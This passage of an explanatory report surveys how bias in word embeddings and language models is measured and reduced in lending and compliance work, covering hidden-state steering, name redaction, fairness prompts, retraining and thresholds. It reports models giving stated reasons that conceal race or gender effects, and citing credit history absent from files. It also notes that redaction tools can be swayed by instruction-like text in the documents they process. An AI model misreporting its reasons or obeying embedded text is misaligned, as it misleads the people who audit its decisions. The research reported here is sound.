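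The researchers began with 95 analogies, such as "man is to educated as woman is to …?" To complete this one, they subtracted the embedding's vector for "man" from its vector for "educated", added the vector for "woman" and found the word nearest the result. They judged whether each answer was stereotyped, wrong (meaning that it made no sense), both or neither.

| Embedding | Stereotyped answers, before hard debiasing | Stereotyped answers, after | Wrong answers, before | Wrong answers, after |
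|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 17 | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| word2vec | 19 | 30 | 22 | 51 |
| Spacy | 24 | 37 | 26 | 53 |
| SBERT | 4 | 29 | 4 | 35 |
| BERT | 16 | 41 | 53 | 87 |
| GPT2 | 5 | 27 | 88 | 90 |

Hard debiasing more than doubled the number of stereotyped answers, partly because it made the embeddings worse in general. After debiasing, Spacy answered "unemployed" to 10 of the 15 analogies about rich and poor. GPT2 gave few stereotyped answers before debiasing, but this is weak evidence of low bias because nearly all of its answers were wrong.

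The researchers then used WEAT to look for ten stereotypes. In GloVe and word2vec, words such as "migrant" and "foreign" were closer to words about risk-taking than words such as "citizen" and "english" were. Hard debiasing cut the effect size from 1.06 to about 0 in GloVe and from 0.77 to 0.04 in word2vec. It worked less well on the link between age and responsibility, where the effect size rose from 0.91 to 1.11 in SBERT.

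The two tests differed on which embedding was most biased. Spacy gave the highest number of stereotyped answers to the analogies, but WEAT detected only one of the ten stereotypes in it. SBERT gave the fewest stereotyped answers, yet WEAT detected three of the stereotypes in it.

WEAT also found no significant link between men and work or women and family in any of the six. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that this differs from the earlier result because they used words such as "he" and "she" instead of first names. But the test probably checked for a link between women and work, since their word lists put women and work first. GloVe's effect size was −0.55, with a p-value of 0.995. In a one-sided test, a p-value so close to 1 means that there is a clear association in the opposite direction to the one tested, so GloVe probably did have the usual stereotype, as did word2vec and Spacy.

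Scoring words along the bias direction gave different results again. In GloVe, "colonel" was among the most male words and "ballerina" among the most female. In GPT2, "quartered" was near one end for all six characteristics and words such as "excavator" and "excuses" were near the other, so these directions clearly had little to do with gender or disability. A common check is how much of the difference between the word pairs the direction explains. GPT2 did best on this check, with the only directions that explained more than 40%, but its scores were the least meaningful.

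Hard debiasing brought the average scores close to zero in most cases, as expected, because it removes what the score measures. To test whether the association itself was gone, Dwyer and colleagues took the 5,000 words with the strongest original scores for each characteristic. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the altered embeddings and used it to predict which side each of the other 4,000 words had originally been on. It was right 92% of the time for gender in GloVe and more than 77% in every other case, compared with 50% for guessing.

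The classifier used each word's five nearest neighbours. Hard debiasing can make "nurse" equally close to "man" and "woman", but "nurse" stays close to "receptionist" and other words that had female scores. The result is convincing for GloVe, but for GPT2 it may only show that words beginning with "exc" are similar to each other.

### Whether embedding scores predict bias in use

Dwyer and colleagues did not test any application built on these embeddings, so their scores can't show whether a customer would get a worse result. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested the connection between embedding bias and application errors in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They deliberately made embeddings more or less biased, built software on each version, and compared the software's errors with the WEAT scores. One program worked out whom a pronoun refers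 to and the others detected hate speech, in English or Spanish.

Across hundreds of trained models, WEAT scores did not consistently correlate with bias in the software. They moderately predicted gender bias in the pronoun task when the software used word2vec, but not when it used another common type of embedding. In a few conditions the correlation was negative, so a better WEAT score went with more biased software.

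Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that measurements of internal bias and of bias in applications often covered different stereotypes. One WEAT list linked boys with mathematics, for example, while the pronoun task was about jobs. When they took the WEAT words from the task, they found moderate to high correlations with some measures of bias in applications but little or none with others. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) likewise found that a strong correlation disappeared when internal bias was measured on a different dataset from the one used for the task.

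Later work on language models gives somewhat more support for internal measures. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same metrics inside and outside the model and found that biases from the original training can carry over to later tasks. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) found a correlation of 0.55 between gender stereotypes in the embeddings and the outputs of LLaMA-2-Chat, and a weaker one in BERT. But *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the evidence for a link comes mainly from tasks where models write text, not from structured decisions like those on loan applications.

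A bank can therefore use embedding scores to decide what to test. If a search tool's embeddings put Arabic names near words about crime, the bank has good reason to run paired tests of that tool with Arabic names. Those tests are still worth running if the embeddings score well.

### Equal approvals, different hidden states

An LLM processes a prompt in a series of layers, each producing a new hidden state. Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but do not speak for it, examined these states in a model whose decisions looked fair.

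Researchers built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan size, loan-to-value ratio and US county, but one had a name typical of white Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans. Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google with 48 layers, had to answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name, a difference that chance easily explains. The model's confidence in its decisions didn't differ significantly between the two groups either.

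For each layer, the researchers then subtracted the hidden state for the white name from the one for the Black name and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying information about race and then suppressing it before it answers.

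The difference began to grow at layer 24 and peaked at layer 46, but at both layers it was about 1% of the size of the hidden state. Much of the increase may therefore come from hidden states getting larger in general.

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers added it back to the hidden state, a technique called steering, which other researchers use as a remedy for bias:

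new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × average difference

The researchers tried strengths from 5 to 40 on 32 applications with white names, all of which the model had approved. At a strength of 40, adding the difference in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of the approvals into denials, but adding it in later layers had little effect. When they added the layer-46 difference at layer 24, a strength of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 decisions. They conclude that the late layers still contain information that could influence a decision, even though the model no longer uses it there. The layer-46 difference is much longer than layer 24's own, so adding it at a strength of 10 was not necessarily a smaller change.

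The effect was lopsided. Pushing applications with Black names towards white names changed far fewer decisions, and denials rarely became approvals in either direction.

**Placebo tests.** Any two names produce slightly different hidden states, so the researchers repeated the experiment with pairs in which both names were white or both were Black. The average differences were much smaller and reversed far fewer approvals, which suggests that the main result depends on the contrast between the two groups of names. But because these differences were smaller, multiplying them by the same strength also changed the hidden states less. Scaling the placebo differences to the same length as the original would be a stricter test.

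Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also showed no gap in approvals and a growing difference in their hidden states. In Qwen, however, steering worked best on approved applications with Black names, the opposite of the result in Gemma. Steering made Llama's output incoherent, so its decisions did not change reliably.

The researchers also looked for the source of the bias using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many features, each ideally with a recognisable meaning. The features that differed most between Black and white names had no apparent connection with race. Information about race may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too coarse to isolate it.

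Tripathy and Buckmann also found that certain prompts, or slight retraining, could bring back a gap in approvals.

### What hidden states prove

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that testing a model's outputs is not enough to show that it is safe to use. They propose that regulators could require suppliers to show that adding such differences to the hidden states does not systematically change decisions. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues offer some support from a different setting in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (2026). They found that training a model to behave well reduced the gender bias in its answers but left the gender associations in its hidden states in place.

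The main objection is that the steering was far stronger than the effect of a name in normal use. Changing a white name to a Black one shifts the hidden state by the average difference, which is a strength of 1. The experiment used strengths of 5 to 40, and at 40 the added shift was about 40% as large as the hidden state. In the earlier paired test, the normal shift changed 22 of 1,500 decisions, in no consistent direction.

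The reversals show that a strong enough push along this direction can change a decision, but not that the model links Black applicants with bad credit. The opposite result in Qwen makes it less likely that the explanation is a common prejudice learned from training text. A model also has to represent names differently for ordinary tasks, such as telling two customers apart.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model can contain an association without acting on it. The study tested eight recent models on Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. Each model estimated the chance that people with a given surname had attended a prestigious university or an elite type of school, and also scored matched applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid.

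Gemini 3.6 Flash put the chance of a high-status education 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, yet the surname had almost no effect on its decisions. In five of the eight models tested, including Gemini, any effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Across all eight, the correlation between the strength of the association and the surname's effect on decisions was only 0.20, which is not statistically significant. Eight models are too few to rule out a real link, and the study asked the models about surnames instead of measuring their hidden states.

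Tripathy and Buckmann's concern matters most to a bank that plans to retrain a model or let staff rewrite its prompts, since an earlier paired test may not cover the new version. Repeating the test after every change can deal with much of that risk, and it is easier than inspecting hidden states, which the bank usually can't do when a supplier hosts the model and returns only its answers.

Removing all information about race from a model could backfire. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after it was trained to behave well. The training reduced openly expressed racial bias, but it made the model more likely to link the word "black" with guilt and weapons when the word could mean either a race or a colour. The model seemed to treat the word as a colour, so the safeguards it had learned for race did not apply.

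## Reducing bias by changing what the model is shown and told

A firm that rents a language model usually can't retrain it or examine its hidden states, but it controls the prompt. It can remove the customer's name, tell the model to be fair, or give it firmer criteria to apply. These remedies take little effort, and a firm can combine them, but none is reliable enough to use without testing.

### Removing names

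The firm can delete fields such as name and place of birth before giving the model the file. Free text takes more work because a name can appear anywhere in a letter or an analyst's note. Redaction software finds each name and replaces it with a label such as "Customer" or "Payee 3". Each person must keep the same label throughout, or the model can't link payments that went to the same person.

Prosecutors in California already use redacted reports on a large scale. State law requires them to make an initial charging decision from police reports with names, race and skin colour removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) built a program for this called bc2, which they describe in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to find the narrative in each report and redact it. A language model suits the task because whether to redact a word depends on its meaning. For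 example, "Will" can be a name or a verb, and "black" can describe a suspect or a car. If the model changes too much of the other text, the program rejects the result and tries again.

In a sample of 1,067 reports, 3.3% still contained at least one name or mention of race or skin colour after redaction, compared with 98.2% before. Fixing errors found when testing earlier versions had cut the failure rate by almost 80%. Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in about 0.7% of the reports they processed in 2025. The two figures cover different reports, but busy readers probably also overlook some details that should have been redacted. A bank should therefore check a sample of redacted reports itself instead of waiting for analysts to complain.

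### What the remaining text reveals

Suppose Samira Haddad, the caterer in Birmingham, applies for a business loan and the lender replaces her name with "Applicant". Her business plan still names her old school, says she takes orders in English and Arabic, and gives her kitchen's postcode. In this invented example, 10% of all applicants have an Arab background. The last column shows how the probability that Samira has an Arab background rises as each clue is added to the ones above it.

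| Detail in the file | Applicants of Arab background with this detail | Other applicants with this detail | Probability that she has an Arab background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | – | 10% |
| School | 3% | 1% | 25% |
| Speaks Arabic | 30% | 2% | 83% |
| Postcode | 8% | 2% | 95% |

The odds start at 1 to 9. The school multiplies them by 3, the language by 15 and the postcode by 4, which makes them 20 to 1. The true odds would be somewhat lower because people in that postcode are more likely to have gone to that school, so the clues overlap. The lender could delete these details too, but it may need the postcode to judge local demand, and speaking Arabic could be good for business.

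Models do react to such clues. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous CVs. Some versions named a historically Black college, Howard or Morehouse, and others named a mostly white one, Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates linked to the Black colleges. A college also signals prestige, so race may not explain the whole difference.

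Walia and colleagues tested how accurately the text of a redacted report still predicts the arrested person's race. Their program removes what the law requires, plus addresses, landmarks and hairstyles. The extra redactions eliminated 43.1% of the predictive signal left by the legal minimum.

### Names that the software misses

Redaction can introduce its own bias if it misses some groups' names more often than others'. Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) tested this in *Behind the Mask* by putting names into 32 sentences from customer service chats, such as "the order is under [name]". They ran the sentences through tools from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The table shows the share of first names that each tool missed.

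| First names | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander, mortgage data | 38.2% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| White, about equally common, mortgage data | 25.3% | 18.6% | 25.8% |
| Black, New York births | 28.9% | 56.3% | 32.6% |
| White, New York births | 26.9% | 29.2% | 25.9% |

Google's tool had a statistically clear gap in both comparisons, Amazon's had one only in the mortgage data, and Microsoft's had none in either. The pattern differed in another sample, where Amazon's tool missed slightly fewer Black names than white ones but considerably more Hispanic ones.

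Very short names and names that are also English words caused many of the misses. The tools had trouble detecting "My" and "So", both Asian names in the data, and missed "Egypt" more often than "Georgia". All three did much better with the full names of members of Congress, though Google's tool still missed 12.1% of the Asian and Pacific Islander names and 6.7% of the white ones.

Those tools are now old, but newer models have a related weakness. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), Pham, Kairouz and colleagues tested 12 LLMs on real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as a place or a mineral. Albanir, for example, is a rare Brazilian name that resembles Albania. The models found a 20% to 40% smaller share of these names than of popular American first names. Later generations of models generally did better, but even the strongest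 missed up to a fifth of the names.

The sentences were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary letters should cause fewer misses. The test also compared rare names with popular ones, which is only indirect evidence about ethnic groups. The software may also follow instructions in the text it is redacting. In one tool, instruction-like text made the unusual names up to four times as likely to be left unredacted. A customer who writes "please keep my name exactly as I spell it" could have the same effect.

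At the rates for Google's 2022 tool, a lender would have removed about four in five of the white names in the mortgage data but only half of the Asian and Pacific Islander names. The files given to the model would then contain names mainly from one group, although the lender believed the files were anonymous. A paired test can detect this only if the tester changes the name in the original document and then runs both versions through the redaction software.

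### Why sanctions screening needs the name

A bank can't hide names from sanctions screening, because the task is to compare them with a sanctions list. If the software replaced "Abdurrahman" with "Customer", it could compare only details such as date of birth and nationality, which many innocent people share with someone on the list.

The bank can still hide the name from later steps. Once it has established that Samira is not on the list, it can call her "the customer" in what it shows the model that reviews her cash deposits. In adverse media screening, the search needs her name, but a separate model could judge how serious an article is from a copy with the names replaced. In MortarBench, models treated a sender's name as a sign of foreign money, which they couldn't do if the name were replaced with "Sender 2". But they also couldn't notice that a sender shares the customer's surname,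 which may matter if the deposit is a gift from a relative. Ordinary code could note in the file that the surnames match without revealing them.

### Telling the model to be fair

One sentence asking GPT-4 Turbo not to be biased closed its approval gap in the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues. According to Karvonen and Marks, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result in 2023. Tamkin's team gave models one-paragraph scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, and either stated each person's race and gender or implied them through names and pronouns. Simple instructions greatly reduced the bias. One instruction prohibited discrimination for or against disadvantaged groups and warned of legal consequences.

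Karvonen and Marks tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt is more realistic. They gave models 111 real CVs from IT workers, with the names changed to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles.

The instructions left almost no racial gap in interview rates when the prompt contained little other text. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gap rose from about 2 percentage points to 11 in Mistral Small, an open-weight model, and reached 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

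When the commercial models had to give a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A bank makes similarly small changes to its prompt when it asks for shorter answers to save money, or tells the model to escalate fewer alerts because analysts are overworked.

Reading the model's reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet gave different decisions on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's race or gender, but never mentioned either as a reason. In one case, its stated reason for accepting an engineer called Tamika Williams was that her military IT skills were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly military.

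An instruction can even make a model's stated reasons worse. In the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues, telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore neighbourhood demographics roughly halved its gap in denials. But the model then cited credit history significantly more often for minority areas in 10 of 15 comparisons, although the applications contained no credit history. It showed no such pattern without the instruction.

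When told to obey fair-lending law, Qwen2.5 gave fewer reasons for denials in majority-Black areas of Illinois than in matched white areas, an average of 4.4 compared with 5.2. But it gave the reason "other" in 68.1% of denials in Black areas and 41.7% of those in white areas, a wider gap than without the instruction. Across the four models, minority areas got "other" significantly more often in 35 of 60 comparisons with the instruction, up from 20 without it.

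### Overcorrection

All the gaps that appeared in Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in one company's description caused these gaps, but removing it made little difference.

Every prompt included an anti-bias instruction, so the experiment can't show whether the instructions caused the reversal. Training is a likely cause, because *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found a similar pattern without one. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, seven significantly favoured candidates with Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points, after correction for testing many models. None significantly favoured white names.

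Instructions to avoid bias can also overcorrect. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) tested 12 combinations of models and prompts on recommendation systems. The instructions made the results fairer overall, but some recommendations favoured one group too much, for example by offering news about women's empowerment. A lender that tests only whether a model disadvantages minorities would miss a preference in their favour, which is also unequal treatment.

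### Editing the hidden states

Karvonen and Marks found a more reliable remedy, but a firm can use it only on a model that it runs itself. Like Tripathy and Buckmann, they used the average difference between hidden states, here for texts about white people and about Black people, to find a direction associated with race. They then moved every hidden state to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

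new hidden state = old hidden state − (old hidden state · *u* − *b*) *u*

Here *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint. If the white average is at 4 along the direction and the Black average is at −2, the midpoint is 1, and the edit moves every application to 1. Hard debiasing of word embeddings moves neutral words to 0 instead. When the researchers tried moving applications to 0 in Gemma-3 models, the models could no longer give valid answers.

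The researchers applied the edit in every layer and made a matching one for gender. These edits reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in all the realistic tests, and usually to less than 1. The race edit also reduced the gap between colleges, although its direction came from separate texts that didn't use colleges to signal race. This is fairly good evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college.

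The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, it raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. If the model had favoured one of two equal-sized groups by 12 points, raising the other group to the same level would have added only 6 points to the overall acceptance rate, so the edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general. A lender would have to check how many more loans the edited model approves and whether those borrowers repay.

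### Fields, policies and fixed reasons

A vague question leaves more room for stereotypes, so a firm can replace free text with labelled fields, give the model a written policy, or make it choose from a fixed list of reasons. These measures make the answers easier to check but don't guarantee fairness.

Agarwal and colleagues gave the model labelled fields and a list of the nine official reasons for denying a US mortgage. Llama 3.1 8B still cited collateral in 39.7% of its denials in Hispanic areas of New York and 25.4% of those in matched white areas. The loan-to-value ratio, the best measure of collateral in the file, was the same in both versions. The list restricted which reasons the model could give but did not make the model base them on the file.

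Written policies have the same weakness, as the date errors in Huyut's sanctions test showed. It is safer to leave exact rules to ordinary code, as Huyut recommends for dates. Code can also reject reasons the file doesn't support, such as "credit history" when the file contains none. The confidence filter in MortarBench similarly discards answers that depend on an assumption.

### Numerical reference points

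A firm can also give the model a number to start from. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked GPT-4 for advice about people with typically Black or white names, such as how much to offer them for a bicycle. They used 42 prompts and 40 names, and ran each combination 100 times. Some prompts gave no details, some included a description, and others included a description and a relevant number, such as the bicycle's estimated value.

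The table shows GPT-4's average answers, with Black names first and white names second.

| Question | No details | Description | Description and number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer for a bicycle | $74 / $154 | $338 / $342 | $394 / $394 |
| Offer for a car | $16,410 / $18,718 | $8,175 / $8,199 | $12,315 / $12,461 |
| Offer for a house | $351,640 / $348,488 | $275,710 / $302,528 | $449,412 / $449,675 |
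| Chance of winning a city council seat | 43% / 43% | 43% / 43% | 45% / 52% |

The description nearly eliminated the gap for the bicycle and the car but created one of about $27,000 for the house. Some of GPT-4's answers included the explicit assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Adding the estimated value cut the house gap to less than $300.

The number had the opposite effect in the council election, where including the $300,000 the candidate had raised opened a gap between the groups. This may be because an estimated price nearly answers the question of what to offer, while campaign funds still need interpretation. The effect could also be specific to one model, since GPT-4o gave both groups a 62% chance.

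A reference number can reduce bias by making the model ignore everything else. In one set of questions, GPT-4 had to predict a new athlete's ranking after reading a description and learning that similar players ranked between 40th and 50th. It answered 45th every time. This treated the athletes equally, but a firm could calculate that midpoint without an LLM.

The number given to the model also has to be fair. In the questions about starting salaries, every candidate for a given job had the same previous salary, so the offers were similar too. Real candidates' previous salaries may reflect past discrimination, which the new offers would repeat. A compliance team might give the model the share of similar customers whose alerts led to a confirmed case. That share would reflect any bias in how investigators chose whom to examine.

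No published study seems to have tested such reference numbers in lending or compliance. Bowen and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo each applicant's income and credit score, and it still penalised applicants whose race was listed as Black. But those numbers describe the applicant and don't suggest an answer. A closer equivalent would be the interest rate the lender normally charges for a similar loan.

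### What to retest after a change

A remedy that works for one model may be wrong for another. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini had no clear gap. If a firm had adjusted its prompt to correct GPT-3.5 Turbo and then switched to GPT-4o-mini, the same adjustment could have increased the bias.

| Change | What to test again |
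|---|---|
| New model or version | Paired tests in both directions, with and without the fairness instruction; redaction misses, if the same model does the redacting |
| New wording or background text | Paired tests on the complete prompt, including all company text |
| Different answer format, such as a bare yes or no | Paired tests of both decisions and stated reasons |
| Stricter or looser standard for approval or escalation | The gap between groups at the new standard |
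| New type of document or new field | Redaction misses by name origin; how well the remaining text predicts the group |
| New reference number | Whether the number itself differs between groups with the same real risk |

The firm should keep a fixed set of test cases to compare results before and after a change, and add new ones when its customers or documents change. It should also repeat the tests regularly, since a hosted model can change without notice.

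## Reducing bias by changing the model or the decision threshold

A firm that runs its own model can retrain it or edit its hidden states, while one that only receives scores from a supplier can still choose its own threshold. The table shows what each remedy requires. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training.

| Remedy | Access needed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on balanced or name-swapped examples | The weights, or a supplier's retraining service | Labelled cases; lists of names to swap, or each person's group for balancing |
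| Fairness penalty | The weights and the training code | Labelled cases and each person's group |
| Editing hidden states | The weights, while the model is running | Pairs of texts that differ only in the group mentioned; test cases |
| Moving the threshold | The scores | Scores and true outcomes; each person's group, to compare the effects |
| Choosing among many models | The ability to train repeatedly | Labelled cases; each person's group, for testing |

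### Retraining on different examples

Balancing means training the model on more examples from groups that are rare in the training data, or giving those examples more weight. It helps when a model makes mistakes because it was trained on too few examples of something, such as letters in a particular dialect, but it doesn't correct wrong labels.

Name swapping, which researchers call counterfactual data augmentation, is meant to break the link between a name and a label. *FairLangProc* (2025), a free software package, offers a one-sided version, which replaces each original text with the swapped one, and a two-sided version, which keeps both.

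Suppose a bank has 100 old files with Arabic names, 30 of them labelled suspicious, and 100 with English names, 10 of them labelled suspicious. Two-sided swapping produces 200 files with each kind of name, 40 of them labelled suspicious, so the name no longer predicts the label. One-sided swapping of every file would reverse the bias, because 30 of the 100 files with English names would now be labelled suspicious and only 10 of the 100 with Arabic names. Neither version changes the rest of the file, so if the customers with Arabic names also sent money to Lebanon, the model can still learn the old difference from the transfers.

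Automatic swaps can also produce nonsense. To avoid this, *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) uses an LLM to choose the most natural replacement from a list, such as "senior researcher" for "young researcher".

Retraining seems to reduce bias more than prompting does. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared LLMs retrained on a full dataset with LLMs given only a few examples in the prompt. The retrained models did significantly better in 72.2% of the fairness comparisons, and adjusting the training data before retraining improved them further. The data were tables, so the results may not apply to letters or case notes.

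### Adding a fairness penalty

Training normally looks for the weights that give the smallest prediction error. With a fairness penalty, it minimises this total instead:

prediction error + λ × unfairness

Unfairness can be any measure of the difference between groups, such as the squared gap between their average scores. The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much extra error to accept in exchange for a smaller gap. The table compares three invented models, with the lowest total in each column in bold.

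| Model | Prediction error | Gap | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | **0.30** | 0.34 | 4.30 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.31 | **0.31** | 0.56 |
| C (same score for everyone) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |

A moderate penalty selects B, which is almost as accurate as A and much fairer, but a heavy penalty selects C, which is perfectly equal but useless. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) reports this problem with data on loan defaults. Small increases in λ often made the model predict that everyone would default or that nobody would, whatever form the penalty took.

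Many US lenders avoid fairness penalties in training because these use each applicant's race or sex, and lenders fear that this counts as direct discrimination even if the finished model never receives the information. According to the interviews in *The Fair Lending Model*, many firms don't let their developers see group data. One engineer described colleagues being told to change a model without seeing the test results that showed what was wrong with it.

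Some lenders use such methods. Upstart, an online lender, describes its own method in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*. In adversarial debiasing, a second model is trained to predict each applicant's group from the first model's output, and training penalizes the first model when those predictions are accurate.

A firm that can't retrain its main model could train a separate one to check its reasoning. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025), an LLM reasoned through each case several times, and the final decision gave less weight to reasoning that the second model scored as biased. This made predictions of reoffending and decisions about social media posts fairer without reducing accuracy. The method may miss bias that doesn't appear in the reasoning, the kind Karvonen and Marks found with CVs.

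### Editing hidden states in a mortgage test

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tried to remove racial bias from mortgage decisions by editing models' hidden states. They simulated 197 applications with the same statistical patterns as real ones from 2019. Five open-weight models judged each application twice, once with the applicant listed as Black and once as white. The prompt also included income, loan amount, credit score, debt-to-income ratio, and loan-to-value ratio. They switched off random variation and forced the models to answer with an interest rate, so any difference between the two answers came from the stated race.

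All five models charged Black applicants more on average, by 5 to 32 basis points. In four of them the gap was larger than the 6.5 basis points that an earlier study found among human lenders after similar adjustments. When the prompt named a university instead of a race, the average gap was 1 to 16 basis points. Applicants from Howard, a historically Black university, paid more than those from Brigham Young University, where almost all students are Mormon. The models may therefore have reacted to religion as well as race.

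To find where the models represent race, Cook and Kazinnik wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white", such as one about a man with good credit applying for a loan. At every layer, they subtracted one sentence's hidden states from the other's. They then combined each layer's differences into a race direction using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most.

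In Mistral, which has 32 layers, the race signal for approval decisions was mostly in the last few layers. For interest rates, it was also strong in some very early layers. The names of the two universities produced strong signals along the same direction, with opposite signs, which is good evidence that the models associate them with race. The analysis can't show which layers cause the gap in interest rates, because the researchers edited all the layers together.

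**The edit.** Like Tripathy and Buckmann's steering, the edit adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states. It uses the race direction and applies it at every layer. The researchers tried 21 values of the multiplier α (alpha) between −0.2 and 0.2 and kept the one that left the smallest average gap. The table gives the results for the full applications. Its gaps are average differences in either direction, so they can be slightly larger than the earlier figures.

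| Model | Gap with race stated, basis points | After the edit | Gap with university named, basis points | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 17.4 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 9.5 | 16.2 | 7.0 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Across these tests and ten others in which the only financial detail was a credit score, the edit reduced the gap by about a third on average. Cook and Kazinnik report reductions of up to 70% in the most biased cases. That is true of Llama 3.1 70B, which had the largest gap in the table, but the largest gap in any test, 110.5 basis points for Command R with only a credit score and race, fell by just 9%.

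The method would be difficult for a lender to use because the researchers edited only one group's applications, so a lender would have to know each applicant's race and run the model differently for one race. The edit by Karvonen and Marks avoids this by moving everyone to the same midpoint. When race was stated, the best result in four of the five models came from editing the white applicants' applications. Since Black applicants were paying more on average, this probably narrows the gap by raising white applicants' rates.

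The right setting also depends on the task and the prompt. When Mistral was given only a credit score and race, the right α was negative for interest rates and positive for approvals. Command R's interest rates were 23 basis points higher for Black applicants in the main test, but 80 to 174 basis points higher for white applicants when the instructions also gave the loan officer's race. An edit tuned on the first prompt could therefore worsen the bias on the second.

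The abstract says that the edit does not impair the model's performance, but the paper reports no measure of decision quality. The applicants were simulated, so none repaid or defaulted. The researchers chose α and measured the improvement on the same 197 applications, so the improvement could be smaller for new applicants. They warn that such edits can have side effects, and advise lenders to audit the edited model's answers separately.

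### Moving the threshold

The decision threshold is the easiest thing to change because the model stays the same. Suppose a system screens 10,000 people, 20 of whom are true cases.

| | Current threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True cases caught | 16 | 12 |
| True cases missed | 4 | 8 |
| False alerts | 600 | 200 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 2.6% | 5.7% |

The stricter threshold prevents 400 false alerts but misses four more true cases. This reduces total harm if a miss is less than 100 times as harmful as a false alert.

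For a lender, a true case is a borrower who would default, and a false alert is a good borrower it refuses. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) cites a rule of thumb that the profit from three good loans covers one default. By that rule, the four extra defaults would cost as much as 12 good loans earn, and the lender would gain 400 good loans. Applying the rule to the earlier formula for weighing false alerts against misses, the lender should approve anyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying.

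A sanctions team can't make this trade-off. The law forbids the bank from dealing with a listed person, and sparing 400 innocent customers a delay does not excuse dealing with four more people on the list. The team has to reduce false alerts with better evidence, such as dates of birth.

Raising the threshold for everyone reduces false alerts in every group, but it may not make the groups more equal. In the earlier example with average scores of 50 and 55, a threshold of 70 flagged 228 of every 10,000 innocent people in one group and 668 in the other. A threshold of 75 would flag 62 and 228. The gap shrinks from 440 people to 166, but innocent people in the second group are now 3.7 times as likely to be flagged as those in the first, up from 2.9 times.

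A bank could equalise false alerts between groups by giving each group its own threshold. Suppose the table describes group B, and group A already has 200 false alerts and 16 of its 20 launderers caught. If the bank applies the stricter threshold only to group B, both groups have 200 false alerts, but the bank catches 80% of the launderers in group A and 60% in group B.

The legal objection to separate thresholds is that two people with the same score would get different treatment because of their group. If the threshold were 70 for group A and 80 for group B, a score of 75 would trigger an alert only for somebody in group A. That looks like direct discrimination against group A, whatever the bank's motive. The bank would also need to know every customer's group when it makes the decision, and estimates from surnames and addresses would put some people in the wrong group.

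### Searching for a less discriminatory model

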